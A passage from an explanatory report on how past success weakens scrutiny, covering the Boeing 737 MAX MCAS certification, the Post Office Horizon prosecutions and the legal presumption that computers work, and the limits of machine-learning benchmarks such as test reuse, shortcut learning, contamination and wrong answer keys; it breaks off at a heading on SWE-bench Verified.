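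Certification rules require more protection against failures with worse effects. MCAS could rely on a single sensor under these rules because Boeing rated its unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". Boeing expected pilots to recognise a runaway stabilizer within seconds and stop it with a procedure they already knew from older 737s. On those aircraft, pulling back on the control column also interrupted any automatic nose-down movement of the stabilizer. Boeing disabled this cutout while MCAS was active, because the system had to work when a pilot was pulling back.

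On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 left Jakarta with a miscalibrated sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain trimmed it back up, and after a five-second pause MCAS pushed again. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people. The false reading also set off a stall warning and alerts about speed and altitude, so the crew had several apparent problems to diagnose at once. They had never heard of MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual with the regulator's agreement.

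Indonesian investigators concluded that Boeing's assumptions about pilots had followed industry guidelines but were wrong. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to an unwanted stabilizer movement without simulating the faulty sensor and the alarms it would cause. When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later reviewed the design, the first two safety issues it listed were the use of a single sensor and the repeated commands.

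### Approval as the twelfth variant

The FAA approved the MAX in March 2017 by amending an existing certificate. The plane was the 12th derivative of the 737, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). For an amended certificate, the manufacturer generally has to meet current rules only for what has changed and whatever the change affects, and the rest of the aircraft can keep its older approval. This is reasonable when the old parts have flown safely for decades, but someone has to decide what counts as a change and what it affects.

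Boeing had a commercial reason to keep the list short. It had promised airlines that 737 pilots could switch to the MAX without simulator training, and it had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if that proved false. The House committee's final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), describes a 2013 Boeing document warning that emphasising MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification and training work. Staff were to present MCAS as an addition to Speed Trim, a system already on the 737.

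The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and foreign aviation authorities, examined the approval in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). It found that Boeing had never evaluated MCAS as a complete, integrated function in its certification documents. The FAA had delegated much of the work to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf, some of whom came under what the panel called "undue pressures". According to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the panel also concluded that the FAA was too little involved, and knew too little about MCAS, to assess Boeing's plans properly.

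Closer scrutiny would very likely have found the flaw in MCAS without difficult analysis. The panel argued that if FAA specialists had fully understood the system, they would probably have demanded a separate analysis, because it used the stabilizer in a new way. That analysis would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the pilots' other means of raising the nose. Boeing had an earlier warning in 2012, when, according to the House committee, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic.

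Later official findings complicated this account but did not overturn it. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's pilot training group about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of them of fraud in 2022. Ethiopia's final report on the second crash, published in December 2022, attributed the sensor's failure to an electrical fault. The NTSB disagreed, arguing that a bird had probably struck the sensor and that the Ethiopian investigators had paid too little attention to the crew's performance. Both agreed that MCAS had pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading.

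Boeing's admission of deception suggests that inherited trust explains only part of what happened. Some people at Boeing probably thought of MCAS as a minor extension of a familiar system, at least before 2016, while others understood that it would be useful if the FAA thought so. The 737's reputation made both the mistake and the concealment easier, because Boeing had usually changed little between models and could plausibly claim to have done so again.

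### What testing cannot show

Regulators want a catastrophic failure condition in a large airliner to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. An aircraft also has many critical systems, so the target isn't unreasonable, but it is difficult to prove that a design meets it.

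By the 3/*n* rule, a manufacturer would need three billion hours without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one per billion hours. That is about 340,000 years for one aircraft. Butler and Finelli (1993) made a similar calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, which would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing. Testing one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years to produce the first failure, which would be the only one the estimate was based on.

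Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after a system has run for *t*₀ hours without failure. If failures occur at a constant but unknown rate, the probability of surviving a further *t* hours is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and about a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. It has an even chance of lasting another billion hours only if it has already run for a billion without failure. Anyone who claims such reliability after a test of practical length is therefore relying almost entirely on beliefs they held before the test.

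Fixing errors found during the test improves reliability less and less, because the errors that occur most often surface first. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each showed up only about once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to one program's bug history and projected that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and testing can rule that out only with another long run without failures.

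Manufacturers might hope to rely on experience with similar products instead. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that has succeeded all *n* times it has been used. If nothing else is known about how often it works, the probability that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If all 11 earlier derivatives of the 737 counted as successes, the 12th would have a 12/13 chance of success, or about 92%. Counting them all is generous to Boeing, since a flaw in the rudder controls of older 737s caused two fatal crashes in the 1990s. The estimate also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones in every way that matters, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity for software.

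Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and thought the basic message still held. Cheap computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but the main doubt was now whether the simulation was realistic and whether the tester could recognise a wrong answer. They also argued that the limit varies between systems, so a nuclear shutdown system with a few lines of code may allow much stronger claims than an air traffic control network.

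Safety engineers disagree about what to do instead. Leveson would keep predicted probabilities out of safety decisions. She cites the US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, which accepts only verifiable facts about a vessel's quality as evidence. The Navy started it after losing the submarine Thresher in 1963. Before then, it had lost a submarine every three years on average, but by 2017 it had not lost one certified under SUBSAFE. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the uncertainty remains whether or not anyone puts a number on it, and that engineers need probabilities to compare safety practices. Leveson has a good case against invented figures such as AECL's five orders of magnitude. But Littlewood and Strigini's formulas also give strong grounds for distrusting such figures, because they show how little a short record without failures can support.

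### How airliners became reliable anyway

Airliners have nonetheless roughly reached the required level. There were 51 fatal commercial accidents in 1929, and John Downer, a sociologist of technology, calculated in a book review of a study of airline risk management that the same rate per mile would now mean more than 7,000 fatal crashes a year. He tries to explain this improvement in *Rational Accidents* (2024). He argues that calculations about new aircraft cannot establish the reliability that regulators claim, yet turn out to be roughly right for largely unrelated reasons.

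Downer summarised the argument in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*. For each additional "nine" of reliability, say from 99.99% to 99.999%, engineers must anticipate events ten times as rare. Eventually, something their tests and models left out will matter. He calls the resulting failures "rational accidents", because the engineers had good reasons for their mistaken beliefs. Manufacturers reduced such accidents over decades by studying crashes and near misses to find what the models had missed. They also kept to much the same basic design and delayed or gave up attractive new materials and technologies, so lessons from one model still applied to the next.

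*Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) uses an accident involving an earlier 737 as its example. In 1988 a large section of roof tore off Aloha Airlines Flight 243 in mid-air, and a flight attendant died. Engineers had expected any crack in the fuselage to stop at a reinforcing strap, but many small cracks had joined up along a row of rivets. Afterwards the industry overhauled how it inspected ageing aircraft. The accident may have been avoidable, since the NTSB faulted Aloha's maintenance programme for missing the damage. Either way, the lesson was useful because airlines were flying many similar fuselages.

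Downer attributes the MAX's crashes to avoidable design shortcomings, even though on paper the aircraft looks like the sort of cautious evolution he recommends. He also says that regulators can never define exactly what counts as a "light modification". If they require more scrutiny for new designs, manufacturers gain from calling their designs old. Slow change therefore protects passengers only if engineers closely examine the few things that did change. The airframe's long record was largely irrelevant to the part of the MAX that failed.

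Downer's explanation is hard to test because airliners are almost its only example. Engines, pilot training and air traffic control improved over the same decades, and nobody can know what would have happened without the accident investigations. Still, testing alone cannot account for airliners' reliability, and learning from experience in service is the most plausible explanation for the rest. Downer concludes that aviation's record is not enough to make other industries' reliability claims credible. Nuclear engineers, for instance, use similar calculations but have far fewer reactors and hours of operation to learn from.

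### Why aviation kept investigating

Scrutiny can increase even after a long run of success, as it did in commercial aviation in the 1990s, when crashes were already rare. According to ISHN's *Workplaces can learn from commercial aviation*, the US fatal accident rate had stopped falling by the early 1990s after decades of improvement, and the industry expected traffic to double within 15 to 20 years. The existing level of safety was no longer adequate, because at a constant rate crashes would double too, and airlines feared the public would notice the number of crashes rather than the rate. In the late 1990s manufacturers, airlines, unions and government agencies formed a joint team to look for hazards in accident and incident data, and fatal accidents fell sharply over the following decade.

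Several conditions made this possible. Crashes were public and impossible to pass off as something else, whereas staff at Yakima briefly suspected that a heating pad had caused a patient's radiation burn. Flight recorders preserved evidence of what had happened. The NTSB was independent of the manufacturers and the FAA, so its investigators didn't have to judge their own earlier decisions. Airlines also had an interest in one another's safety, because a crash by one could frighten passengers away from all of them.

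Near misses needed different arrangements because the people involved could often keep quiet. From 1976 NASA ran a confidential reporting system for pilots and others, and the FAA offered some protection from penalties to those who reported unintentional violations. LSE's *Why flying is safer than ever* (2018) credits the industry's progress to this emphasis on learning over punishment, but adds that the industry took the matter seriously only after many accidents. Downer would add that manufacturers had to pay for research into failures and accept findings that they were at fault.

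These conditions can weaken even in aviation. The night before Flight 610 crashed, another crew had the same trouble with the same aircraft. They switched off the electric trim and landed safely, but their report left out important details, and the aircraft flew again the next morning. Investigators identified MCAS's role within weeks of the crash, and the FAA issued instructions to pilots. An internal FAA analysis that December estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people, and regulators around the world grounded the MAX within days. Before the MAX could fly again in the United States in late 2020, Boeing had to make MCAS compare both sensors and act only once each time they detected a high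 angle of attack.

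## The Post Office Horizon scandal: a law that presumed computers work

Unlike a plane crash, which is obvious to everyone, an error in a shop's accounts can look just like theft. From 1999 the Post Office, a company owned by the British government, installed a computer system called Horizon in its branches. Over the following years, courts relied on Horizon's figures to convict more than 900 people who ran or worked in the branches, mostly of theft, fraud or false accounting. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them between 1999 and 2015, nearly one a week. *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) reports that other victims went through bankruptcy, family breakdown and homelessness, and that at least seven people killed themselves.

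### From a repeated keystroke to a debt

Self-employed sub-postmasters run most Post Office branches. Horizon, which Fujitsu and its subsidiary ICL built, recorded every sale, payment and cash delivery, and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. Every month or so, the sub-postmaster counted the cash and stock. If the count was lower than Horizon's figure, the branch had a shortfall.

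The contract made sub-postmasters liable for losses caused by their own carelessness or error, but the Post Office also demanded payment for shortfalls that nobody could explain. From 2005, sub-postmasters could not open the next period's accounts without paying the shortfall or accepting it as a debt, and the terminal had no option for disputing it.

The High Court's *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019) describes a bug named after Dalmellington, a town in Scotland. In October 2015 a sub-postmistress there moved £8,000 in cash from her main branch to an outreach service, a part-time counter for places without a post office. When she recorded the cash as received, the screen should have closed, but it stayed open, so she pressed the key again. Horizon recorded a new delivery each time. After four presses it showed that £32,000 had arrived instead of £8,000. At the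 next count her accounts would have shown a £24,000 shortfall, although no cash was missing.

Her case came to light and she did not have to pay. Fujitsu then searched its records and found 112 such duplicates at 88 branches since 2010. Staff or sub-postmasters had corrected 108 of them individually at the time, but for five years nobody had traced the duplicates to a common cause. Users of the Therac-20 had similarly replaced blown fuses without tracing the cause.

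### Guilty pleas

A sub-postmaster who could not pay a shortfall and feared losing the branch might sign accounts stating that the cash was there. This was false accounting, whatever had caused the shortfall. The Post Office, which investigated its own cases, often charged theft as well, then dropped that charge in return for a guilty plea to the lesser charge of false accounting.

Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop and post office in Hampshire, pleaded guilty to false accounting over about £36,000. The Post Office's investigator had reported finding no evidence of theft. The plea deal required her to repay the money and agree not to blame Horizon. Because of pleas like hers, in many cases no court examined the software. The pleas also distorted Horizon's track record, because each software error that led to a conviction was recorded as a sub-postmaster's dishonesty instead of a computer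 failure.

### Section 69 and its repeal

English law once required prosecutors to show that a computer was working. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) reproduces the rule, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. Courts could admit a computer-produced document as evidence of a fact only if someone showed that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking improper use had made it inaccurate. They also had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document.

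In 1997 the Law Commission, the official body that advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section without replacing it. Parliament did so in 1999, and the repeal took effect in 2000, while the Post Office was still installing Horizon in its branches. The commission thought that increasingly complex systems were making the rule hard to satisfy, which is an argument about opacity. It also believed that most computer errors were either obvious at once or came from entering the wrong data, which looks like confidence built on everyday success. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) suggests that "with familiarity came trust", but this fits only the second reason.

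Courts then relied on a common-law presumption that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. The presumption applied to computers in general, so a new system benefited as much as one with 20 years of reliable use. There had been reason to doubt Horizon since 1998, when two reviewers inside ICL found the code for its counter software so poor that they wanted part of it rewritten. Managers decided to keep the code.

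The presumption was fairly easy to rebut in theory but hard to rebut in practice, because Fujitsu held the evidence. According to the ministry, once a defendant shows that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution has to prove that it was working. But Fujitsu kept the full transaction records and a Known Error Log, which described faults its support staff had already met. Sub-postmasters could print only limited reports, and only for recent weeks. To persuade a judge to order disclosure, the defence needed to say what fault it was looking for, and it usually couldn't do that without the logs.

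Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, fought the charge anyway. Her lawyers asked for Fujitsu's records several times, but her expert did not have full access and could offer little beyond hypothetical faults. In October 2010 a jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

Judges could be dismissive too. June Tooby, a postmistress, defended herself in a case involving Capture, an earlier Post Office program that ran from floppy disks. Lord Beamish, who has campaigned for sub-postmasters for some 15 years, told the House of Lords that she explained why she thought the computer was wrong, and that the judge would not listen (Parallel Parliament, *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*, 2026).

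### What "robust" left out

Campaigners led by Alan Bates, a former sub-postmaster, eventually got the records through a group action. Even with 555 claimants, they had to overcome the Post Office's resistance to disclosing the Known Error Log.

In its written submissions for the 2019 trial, the Post Office called robustness "the critical question" and focused on how likely and how extensive errors were. Horizon processed nearly all of its millions of transactions correctly, and the company argued that this made a bug very unlikely to explain any particular claimant's losses.

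That argument fails because the people prosecuted ran branches with unexplained shortfalls, not branches chosen at random. If 12,000 branches balance their accounts 12 times a year and Horizon creates a false shortfall in only one account in 10,000, it produces about 14 false shortfalls a year, or more than 200 in 15 years. If *b* is the share of accounts with a false shortfall and *t* the share with a shortfall caused by theft, the probability that an unexplained shortfall is false is *b*/(*b* + *t*). When theft is as rare as software error, half the shortfalls that reach an investigator are false, even though Horizon is right about 99.99% of accounts.

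Mr Justice Fraser rejected the statistical case in December 2019. He found that the version of Horizon in use until 2010 was "not remotely robust" and that its replacement was only slightly better until 2017 (High Court, 2019). He accepted that most of the 29 bugs the claimants relied on were real, and he compared the Post Office's denials to maintaining that the earth is flat.

### Reopening the cases

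The judgment did not itself overturn any convictions. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39, holding that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability or disclose what it knew. Most of the others still stood in January 2024, when an ITV drama about Bates caused public outrage. That May, Parliament passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act, which quashed hundreds of convictions without requiring anyone to appeal. Scotland passed its own Act.

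The Westminster Act left out cases that the Department for Work and Pensions had prosecuted. The department prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters for benefits fraud, and the Post Office supported these prosecutions. Computer Weekly's *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reported in July that the department's reviews of those cases were still unfinished.

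A public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its final report in July 2025, on the human cost and on compensation. The other five volumes will cover Horizon's history. In *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (2026), dated 8 July, he said he would publish them together and was still "some months away" from finishing. He had begun sending warning letters to the people and organisations he intended to criticise.

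### Trust or concealment

The Post Office's own conduct after 2010 is hard to describe as black-boxing, because people there were discussing Horizon's faults. The High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) begins with the Receipts and Payments Mismatch bug, which occurred mostly between August and October 2010. If a clerk cancelled at a certain point while closing the accounts, a discrepancy disappeared from the branch's figures but stayed in the Post Office's central ones. Notes of a meeting between Post Office and Fujitsu staff about the bug include a warning that it could affect legal cases and give branches "ammunition to blame Horizon". A report on the bug reached the Post Office's criminal lawyers three days before Misra's trial began. Nobody gave it to her defence, although the Fujitsu engineer who wrote it testified for the prosecution.

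In 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that this engineer had known of bugs he had not disclosed, so past convictions might be unsafe. A few weeks later the barrister recorded being told that someone had ordered minutes of meetings about Horizon's problems to be shredded. The Post Office largely stopped prosecuting on Horizon evidence, but did not show the advice to the people whose convictions it had already secured.

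The case for misplaced trust is stronger for the earlier years and for people outside the small group who handled bugs. Helpline staff, auditors and many managers saw only a system that usually worked. Defence lawyers advised clients to plead guilty. The pattern also resembles MacKenzie's certainty trough. In 2006 a Fujitsu support engineer was working on a fault that had caused false shortfalls at a branch in Falkirk. She noted that it had affected several sites most weeks for years, and she kept the file open because she did not believe the supplier's assurance that it was fixed. At the time, Post Office prosecutors, who depended on Fujitsu's assurances, were telling courts that Horizon was reliable.

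Williams's first volume is consistent with both explanations. It found that a number of Post Office employees knew, or at least should have known, that the original Horizon could make errors. *Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* (Payne, 2025) reports that the volume also found that the organisation nonetheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Employees who only should have known may have stopped looking for errors, but that would not explain the conduct of any who knew.

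An internal Post Office report from August 2010 defended Horizon and argued against an independent review, partly because the Post Office would have to disclose any review in court. Prosecutions would then have to stop, and the Court of Appeal might question past ones. The convictions were part of Horizon's apparent success, and by then they had become a reason not to examine it. Success reduced scrutiny here by giving people something to protect, rather than through the forgetting that Latour described. Outsiders' trust in computers then made the concealment much easier to sustain.

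### Whether the old rule would have helped

When the government opened its review of the presumption, it attributed the miscarriages of justice to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, according to the technology news site DIGIT. The government added that changing the presumption would not stop a party from misleading a court.

Lord Beamish described a Northumberland postmistress whom the Post Office prosecuted in 1998, when section 69 was still in force, and who learned only in February 2026 that her conviction had been overturned. The section was also easy to satisfy, since courts had accepted evidence from a witness familiar with a computer's operation instead of an expert's. Long after the repeal, Fujitsu's standard witness statements still included a declaration, in nearly the words of section 69, that the system had been operating properly, and the Post Office could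 probably have used it to meet the old requirement.

Access to the Known Error Log would have helped defendants more, because the log described Horizon's faults in plain terms and an expert could have compared them with a branch's records. A rule requiring the prosecution to prove that Horizon worked would have helped mainly by giving defendants a reason to demand the log and a Fujitsu witness to cross-examine about it.

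### The review, and what it means for AI

The Ministry of Justice called for evidence on the presumption from January to April 2025. Its proposed reform would cover evidence "generated by software, including Artificial Intelligence and algorithms", with Horizon as one example. It would exclude material that a device "merely captured or recorded", in which the ministry includes text messages, photographs, breathalyser readings and reports on the contents of phones. That distinction seems hard to defend, because a breathalyser also uses software to turn a sensor's signal into a number. On its page in September 2026, the ministry still promised a summary of the responses "in due course".

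Members of the House of Lords tried to change the law sooner. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed reinstating section 69, arguing in Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) that a lone defendant cannot "look in the black box". In March she proposed abolishing the presumption and admitting contested computer evidence only when the court was reasonably satisfied it was reliable. She withdrew both amendments, the second after the minister, Baroness Levitt, offered to deal with the problem through court rules.

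Ministers in successive governments had resisted changing the law because, they said, almost every criminal case now involves computer evidence, and proving its reliability would cause long delays. Baroness Kidron replied that evidence this common could hardly be left above the law. According to Hansard, Lord Arbuthnot cited a letter from the minister describing stricter requirements in France, Germany and India, and observed that courts there had kept functioning. A compromise would be to vary the burden with the complexity of the system. Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence*, propose that the prosecution show reliability under one of three levels of scrutiny, depending on that complexity.

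Work on the court rules has been slow, and they seem narrower than the peers wanted. According to the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026), members worried about "potentially severe consequences" if prosecutors had to establish in every case that a computer worked. They approved draft rules on hearsay and direct evidence from the same computer system, for ministers to discuss with the peers. The committee's next set of rules, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, mostly took effect in October and did not change the part on hearsay. The presumption therefore still applies, with no exception for AI.

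Applying the presumption to AI raises a difficulty that Horizon did not. When Horizon recorded one delivery four times, it was plainly malfunctioning. But a face-matching system that wrongly identifies 1 person in 1,000 may be working as its developers expect when it picks out the wrong suspect. Proof that it was "operating properly" would give a jury little evidence of whether this match was correct. The court would also need to know the system's error rate on similar images and roughly how many people it had searched.

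## Machine learning benchmarks: accuracy accepted in place of explanation

English courts presumed, without asking for evidence, that Horizon worked. Machine-learning researchers do ask for evidence before accepting a new method, but since the late 1980s they have mostly asked for a benchmark score, which does not show how a system reaches its answers. Two sociologists argue that the field came to treat explanation as optional because the scores kept rising.

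### How accuracy became the measure

From the 1950s to the 1980s, the main US funder of AI was the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which gave a few leading scientists large grants and asked for little in return. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, quote a DARPA-commissioned history that describes programme managers who lacked the expertise to judge a project and instead watched the presenter for signs of nervousness. Researchers showed off programs that solved small puzzles and promised to solve larger problems later. In the 1980s companies invested heavily in expert systems, which drew conclusions from rules supplied by specialists. When these systems failed on harder problems, much of the money for AI disappeared.

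In 1985 a DARPA manager, Allen Sears, proposed paying for measured results. Teams would compete to transcribe recordings their programs had never processed, the most accurate program would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. The first contest, in 1987, was between a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University and a statistical model from the company BBN. BBN's model won narrowly, although linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". The following year, with five more teams competing, it beat the rule-based system decisively. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) says the poor results of 1987 helped cause the collapse in funding. Koch and Peterson, who interviewed people who ran the contests, put the collapse first. Their order seems more likely, since leading researchers were already warning about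 expert systems in 1984.

Early benchmarks therefore put AI under closer scrutiny than it had faced before, and they settled decades-old arguments. But the contest scored systems only on how many words they got right, so making a system understandable did not raise a team's score.

For about 25 years, researchers continued to judge methods by other standards as well as accuracy. Papers often included a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples, so methods that needed little data compared well. Theorists preferred simpler models. Decision trees, whose predictions a person can trace step by step, were popular in the 1980s and early 1990s. The leading methods were close enough in accuracy that researchers could choose between them on other grounds.

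In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet image recognition contest with an error rate more than ten percentage points below any rival's. Its design was nearly the same as a 1989 network's, but it had 60 million adjustable numbers instead of about 10,000. Graphics chips and a set of 1.3 million labelled images had made a network of that size practical. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, kept improving as researchers added data and computing power, while other methods benefited less from both. Deep learning was now the most accurate method and also one of the hardest to explain.

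### What the interviews and paper counts show

Koch and Peterson drew on 45 interviews with researchers, officials and executives and about 90,000 papers published at 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018. They searched the papers for keywords belonging to five approaches to AI and estimated how quickly researchers published on each. The number of deep learning papers began rising rapidly in 2013, while output on the other approaches stayed roughly flat, so their share of the growing field shrank.

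Interviewees explained why few people tried other approaches. A scientist at Apple said that adding data and computation was the easiest option because it guaranteed some improvement, whereas nobody could predict an intellectual breakthrough. Researchers also relied on a narrow set of tests. In an interview with AIhub, a researcher who had tracked dataset use across some 400 institutions said that about 12 of those institutions had created the datasets that accounted for at least half of all usage. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) gives the example of Perspective API, a tool that scores comments for toxicity. Whole research communities based their work on its single, questionable definition of toxicity.

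This evidence shows that deep learning crowded out its rivals, and roughly when, but it is weaker on why. The keyword counts track methods, so they don't measure whether reviewers stopped asking for explanations. The interviewees were sometimes recalling decisions from decades earlier. And nobody can observe a field that had the same chips and data but no benchmarks. Deep learning might have won there too, because companies could sell what it produced.

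Koch and Peterson's own chronology also suggests that benchmarks alone weren't enough to make the field accept accuracy in place of explanation, since explainable methods did well under them from 1987 until 2012. A later version of the paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes influence in both directions. Benchmarks rewarded large networks for their accuracy, and the networks' opacity then made it harder for peer reviewers to judge them on anything else. That seems a better account than one in which benchmarks were the sole cause.

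### Alchemy and steam engines

The loss of theory became a public dispute in December 2017 at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht received an award there for a 2007 paper. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi recalled that a "rigor police" at the conference had once kept researchers honest, and said that machine learning had become alchemy. He granted that alchemists had advanced metallurgy and glassmaking. But they had also believed they could turn base metals into gold, and he did not want systems used in health care to rest on that kind of knowledge.

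Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who then led AI research at Facebook, was furious. According to Koch and Peterson, he compared researchers who stick to methods they can analyse, even when others work better, to someone who looks for lost car keys under a street light because the light is good there. He also argued that working technology has usually come before the theory of it. His best example is the steam engine, which had been pumping water out of mines for more than a century when Sadi Carnot published the first theory of its efficiency in 1824.

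The treatment of scurvy is a better example for Rahimi's side than alchemy. In the 1790s the Royal Navy began issuing lemon juice to its crews, and the disease almost vanished from its ships. Nobody knew that vitamin C was responsible. In the 1860s the navy changed to West Indian limes, whose juice contained much less of it. Steamships had shortened most voyages by then, so few sailors were away from fresh food long enough to fall ill, and people continued to trust the juice. Scurvy crippled a British Arctic expedition in 1875–76. The treatment had worked for decades, but because nobody knew why, nobody could tell which change would ruin it.

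LeCun was right about how inventions tend to arrive, but that doesn't conflict with Rahimi's concern, which was when people can safely rely on them. LeCun's attitude prevailed within the field, and researchers sometimes expressed it as a joke. Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the design behind today's language models, ended a 2020 paper by attributing the success of some variants of that design to "divine benevolence".

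In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026), who works at Google DeepMind, argues that researchers could postpone theory because scaling reduced the need for explanations. Improving a system used to mean designing a better algorithm, which required understanding. Once larger networks reliably performed better, researchers could improve them by adding data and computing power. Nguyen adds that performance tests have come to substitute for understanding, whereas in aeronautics they check designs that theory already constrains.

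Nguyen argues that success reduced the incentive to understand networks that had always been opaque. This is an analysis of the field's history, and Nguyen doesn't measure the effect. It applies mainly to people who want better performance. A patient or a regulator may want an explanation for other reasons, though some philosophers argue that accuracy alone can justify relying on a medical system. Nguyen notes that the older rule-based programs were easy to follow but failed outside narrow settings, so the field did not give up an explainable alternative that worked as well.

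### Benchmarks that should not have worked

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians advise researchers to lock test data away and use it once, but machine-learning researchers put it on the internet and reused it for years.

A standard calculation shows how much a test set can be reused. Suppose researchers fix *k* models in advance and test them all on the same *n* items, drawn at random. With 95% confidence, every measured accuracy is then within √(ln(40*k*)/(2*n*)) of the accuracy the model would have on unlimited data of the same kind. CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles, has 10,000 test images. For one model, the margin is 1.4 percentage points. For 15,000 models, about the number of papers that have reported results on CIFAR-10, it is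 only 2.6 points.

The formula assumes that nobody designs a model after seeing how earlier ones scored, but people working on CIFAR-10 did. They kept whatever raised the score, so their models could have fitted the quirks of the 10,000 test images and little else.

Researchers later found that the models that ranked highest on CIFAR-10 also tended to rank highest on ImageNet, and that ImageNet's ranking carried over to many other datasets. One group built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that matched ImageNet in size but was otherwise as different from it as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the ranking was the same. The models' accuracies did not carry over, even between similar datasets.

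Hardt concludes that benchmarks contribute to science mainly by ranking models. That is a good defence of benchmarks for researchers choosing between designs. It is much less useful to someone who wants to know how often a product will fail, because that depends on the model's accuracy, which changes with the data.

The ranking has also become less dependable for language models. They train on large parts of the internet, and a weaker model may score higher because it has seen more material like the test. Hardt proposes training all models on the same practice material before comparing them. Many benchmarks now also combine dozens of tasks into one ranking, and adding a few weak models to the comparison can change the order at the top.

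### What a high score can hide

A system can score well on a benchmark by using a method that fails on other data. Nguyen cites a well-known study in which image classifiers recognised cows far more readily on grass than on a beach. Suppose 980 of 1,000 cow photographs in a test show grass. A classifier that responds only to the grass would score 98% on them but miss every cow on a beach. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Testers could expose it if they thought to include a few beach photographs, but not by adding more photographs from the same source. The Go program KataGo and the chatbot model GPT-4o also each had a serious fault despite strong results.

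Two models with the same score may behave differently in use. In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google trained groups of models that differed only in the random numbers they started from. The image classifiers in one group had nearly equal accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet test, but their accuracy varied more on pixelated or low-contrast pictures. Models for detecting diabetic eye disease also performed alike until the team tested them on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. The team called the problem underspecification, meaning that many different solutions do equally well on the training data and the test. A developer who picks the model with the highest score is then choosing at random with respect to anything the test doesn't measure.

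Test questions can also leak into the training data. If a model has memorised a share *c* of the answers and solves a share *a* of the remaining questions, it scores *c* + (1 − *c*)*a*. For example, a model that can solve 60% of the problems without having memorised the answers will score 70% if it has memorised a quarter of them. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a 2024 study of two popular coding tests, which found that performance differed by 32% to 62.5% between the problems most similar to models' training data and those least similar. Some of that gap may exist because common problems are easier.

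Finally, the answer key may be wrong. MMLU is a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and technology executives have quoted their companies' scores on it to shareholders. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that two researchers gave 5,406 of the questions to 12 models and examined 69 disputed answers. In 63 cases the official answer was wrong, and in 61 the models' shared answer was right. These errors affect about 1.2% of the questions tested, which hardly matters when models score 60% but can determine the ranking of models that all score above 90%.

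### SWE-bench Verified

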